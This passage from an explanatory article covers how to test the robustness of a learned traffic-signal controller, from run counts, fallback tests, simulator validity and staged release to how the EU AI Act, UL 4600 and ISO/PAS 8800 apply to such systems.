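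The fallback needs its own test at full load. Suppose it is a fixed timetable that can serve 42 cars a minute. That is enough on ordinary mornings, when 40 arrive each minute. In the surge, however, its backlog reaches 360 cars, and with spare capacity for only two cars a minute, it needs three hours to clear them, which is two hours over the recovery limit.

The handover to the fallback can also go wrong. The tester should disable all twelve detectors when the queue is longest, measure how long the system takes to switch, and check that it switches back properly after the repair. If one power cut would send 40 junctions to the fallback together, the test should include all 40, particularly if any of them would need a human operator. Many requests for help could then arrive at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

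### How many runs are enough?

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000.

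Under this rule, one unlucky run can make a good controller fail the test. Allowing one or two failures makes this less likely but requires more runs. The next table shows how many runs it takes to demonstrate a failure rate below one in 1,000.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

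The tester has to choose a row in advance. Suppose someone plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure, and adds 1,750 more to try to meet the second row instead. A controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

The runs also have to be independent, and different random seeds don't guarantee this. If 3,000 runs replay traffic from ten recorded days, and failures depend mainly on the day, the effective number of runs is close to ten. Ten independent runs with no failures rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent.

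The grid can't establish a low failure rate either. It reuses the same 30 arrival patterns so that the effects of different faults can be compared, and 30 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent for any combination. The grid can reveal serious weaknesses, but measuring the failure rate requires new, randomly drawn mornings in which faults and surges are as common as they are in the city.

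### How often each kind of morning occurs

A controller can meet the claim and still have little chance of a clean record. With a true rate of 0.7 failures per 1,000 mornings, it would get through 3,000 runs without a failure only 12 per cent of the time. When the margin is this narrow, it is more efficient to measure the failure rate for each kind of morning separately and weight it by how often that kind occurs:

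overall failure rate = Σ (share of mornings × failure rate on such mornings).

Suppose a detector fault occurs on 10 per cent of mornings and a demand surge on 2 per cent. If the two are independent, they coincide on 0.2 per cent of mornings. If a quarter of surges come with a fault, perhaps because storms cause both, they coincide on 0.5 per cent.

| Kind of morning | Failure rate | Share if independent | Failures per 100,000 mornings | Share if a quarter of surges bring a fault | Failures per 100,000 mornings |
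|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001% | 88.2% | 1 | 88.5% | 1 |
| Fault only | 0.2% | 9.8% | 20 | 9.5% | 19 |
| Surge only | 0.5% | 1.8% | 9 | 1.5% | 8 |
| Both | 20% | 0.2% | 40 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Total (rounded) | | 100% | 70 | 100% | 127 |

The claim allows 100 failures per 100,000 mornings. The controller passes in the first case and fails in the second, although it behaves the same way in both. The verdict changes when about 18 per cent of surges bring a fault. A test report should state this break-even point with the result.

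More simulation would hardly help. A thousand runs with both disturbances already measure the 20 per cent failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, and an error of that size would change the first total by only five. The city needs better records of how often faults and surges coincide. One junction has about five surges a year on weekday mornings, so ten years of its records would contain only about 52. About five of these would include a fault if faults were independent of surges, compared with 13 if a quarter of surges included one. The city could learn which is closer to the truth sooner by using records from many similar junctions, though 50 junctions affected by the same storm provide closer to one independent observation than 50.

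### When the simulator is wrong

The 3/n bound applies to the simulated junction. Suppose a fault reduces capacity to 48 cars a minute in the simulator but to 44 at the real junction, because real drivers move off more slowly. In the simulator, the queue clears in 30 minutes and the controller passes every run. At the real junction, the backlog reaches 320 cars and takes 80 minutes to clear, so the controller would miss the limit in every such surge. Running the simulator a million times would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate at the simulated junction.

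Many assumptions can cause an error like this. In the software of Nguyen and colleagues, drivers begin to slow for an incident when it is within their stopping distance:

distance in metres = 0.278 V t + 0.039 V²/a,

where V is the speed in km/h, the reaction time t is 2.5 seconds and the deceleration a is 3.4 m/s². At 50 km/h this gives about 63 metres. The values come from American road-design guidelines, which have to allow for slow reactions, so many real drivers may brake later. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that studies of learned signals under incidents generally leave out drivers who change their route. If many drivers avoid a jam, the surge at this junction may be milder than in the simulator, but the next junction may get a surge that nobody tested.

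The most relevant check is to simulate a past event that the engineers didn't use to tune the simulator. For example, they can enter the arrivals from last year's stadium concert and the old controller's green times, then compare the simulated queue with the real one. If the real queue took 35 minutes to clear and the simulated one took 20, the simulator isn't accurate enough to support the robustness claim, however well it matches ordinary mornings. Repeating the tests in a second simulator also helps, but both may share mistaken assumptions about drivers.

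### From recordings to real streets

*Replayed data* from real detectors contain faults that nobody thought to simulate, including several detectors failing together. They are good for testing whether the software recognises a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. But the recording can't show how queues would change under a new controller. If the learned policy would have given green a minute earlier, the recording still shows the queue that built up under the old controller.

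*Hardware tests* connect the real signal cabinet to a simulated junction. An engineer can unplug a detector and see whether the controller then receives a zero, a constant call or nothing at all. Testing all 298 ways to unplug one, two or three of twelve detectors takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. Because the hardware runs in real time, 3,000 six-hour mornings would take two years, so these tests can't replace simulation for estimating failure rates.

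During silent running, which the hotel cooling system called shadow mode, the old controller still runs the lights. This can reveal strange commands from the new controller and also test the simulator. Every few minutes, engineers can start the simulator from the measured queues, run it with the green times the old controller used, and compare its forecast with what happens. A month at one junction has only about a one in three chance of including a surge, so silent running should last longer or cover more junctions.

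Only live use tests the complete feedback loop, and a *staged release* limits the harm if something goes wrong.

| Stage | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|
| Silent running at ten junctions | Three months, with at least one surge and ten real detector faults |
| Live at one junction at midday, with an engineer present | Two weeks within all limits, including planned disconnections of detectors |
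| Live at the same junction all day | Three months within all limits |
| Live at ten junctions in different districts | Six months, with results close to the simulator's predictions |
| Live at 100 junctions | Continued monitoring, with the old controller ready to take over |

At the last stage, 30 weekdays provide 3,000 junction-mornings. If the simulated rate of 0.7 per 1,000 is right, the city should expect about two failures. If failures are independent, the chance of six or more is only 2 per cent, so six is a reasonable threshold for stopping to investigate. One storm could cause six failures in a single morning and stop the release even though the simulated rate was right. Stopping by mistake would do little harm, and the failures would still be worth investigating because identical controllers share the same weaknesses.

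### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its technical duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures but sets no limit on the loss of performance. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* adds mechanisms for safely interrupting operation. Interrupting a traffic signal's operation by switching it to flashing amber could cause a severe jam in rush hour, which is another reason to test the fallback at full load.

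appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. Two other articles make the duty more specific. Article 9 requires testing before a system enters service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the supplier has defined in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the supplier tested and that users can expect. The claim and test plan above would be one way to meet both.

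These duties were originally due to apply to traffic control from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council changed the law in July 2026. The amended articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give these dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
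| High-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in service before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 |

A city that installs a high-risk controller in early 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. For driverless cars, the Act's technical requirements mostly take effect through separate vehicle legislation.

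The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for the delay. If a supplier follows an officially published standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. In the meantime, suppliers can use national guides. For example, the guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has sections on resistance to errors and on backup plans.

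The law also affects staged release. According to the July regulation, Article 60 of the Act allows tests of Annex III systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The authorities have to approve the plan, and a test can last at most six months, with one six-month extension. A six-month trial at a single junction would include only two or three surges.

### Is a traffic signal high-risk?

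A traffic controller is classified as high-risk only if its AI is a *safety component* in the management of road traffic. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the operator must also be a *critical entity*, an organisation that a member state has formally identified as providing an essential service. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another, although drivers face the same danger in both. Operators don't have to tell suppliers their status, so a supplier may not know which rules apply. The draft suggests that operators can require compliance in their contracts.

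The draft's high-risk list includes AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the signals, but excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing them.

However, the draft dates from May 2026, before the July amendment changed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned controller still seems to count, at least at busy junctions, because it can cause gridlock without showing conflicting green lights, and the draft cites obstructed ambulances as a danger when a similar system fails. A supplier could argue that the controller doesn't count because it only reduces delay, and separate hardware in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting greens.

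The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. They won't be binding, but regulators will use them as a starting point. Until they appear, a designated road operator would be wise to treat a learned signal controller as high-risk.

The draft says that a controller's risk classification should take into account whether a backup could prevent the harm. A good fallback might therefore help to take the controller out of the high-risk category and exempt it from the legal duty to be resilient. If this argument is allowed, it should depend on evidence that the fallback works during a surge and doesn't use the same faulty detectors. The fallback test in the plan would supply that evidence.

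### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two standards for vehicles offer a more detailed approach, although neither covers traffic signals. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety of autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a *safety case*, a written argument that the product is acceptably safe, supported by evidence and open to independent assessment. The developer must identify hazards, justify assumptions and monitor indicators that show when an assumption is wrong. In the traffic example, one indicator would be the share of surges accompanied by a detector fault. If it rose above 18 per cent, the argument that the controller meets its failure limit would no longer hold.

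ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends existing vehicle-safety standards to errors caused by training data or the limits of a trained model. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, show that the data and tests are adequate, and keep monitoring the system in use. Developers of a traffic-signal controller would similarly start from dangers such as a blocked ambulance and work out how long any road may go without a green light.

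Neither standard sets a general pass mark, such as one failure in 1,000 runs. Developers have to set their own criteria and defend them.

### Should the rules set a number?

A fixed threshold would let a city compare suppliers and reject a controller that misses it. Without one, weak tests can satisfy a formal check. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the legal duty into yes-or-no items, including whether the supplier has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A report on a test in which one detector fails for five minutes on a quiet morning might be enough for a yes. A supplier that sets its own threshold also has an incentive to choose one that its product already meets.

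But a failure limit means little unless the test conditions are stated too. The example controller passes or fails the same limit depending on how often faults and surges are assumed to coincide, so a supplier under pressure could choose the more favourable assumption. The right limit also depends on the harm. One failure in 1,000 mornings may be acceptable if it causes a long queue, but not if it causes a collision. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues for matching duties to the severity and uncertainty of the risk, and draws on the "reasonably practicable" approach in safety regulation. Under that approach, a developer has to keep reducing a risk until the burden of further measures would far outweigh their benefit. A fixed limit could weaken this incentive, because a supplier that meets it has little legal reason to improve further.

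A single failure-rate limit for all high-risk AI would make little sense, since the category includes systems unrelated to traffic. A standard for traffic signals could more usefully specify the test conditions, including the fault types, the demand surge and the comparator, and require suppliers to publish their results. Each city could then set its own limit in the contract. Setting that limit would still take some expertise, and a small city might reasonably prefer a national minimum.
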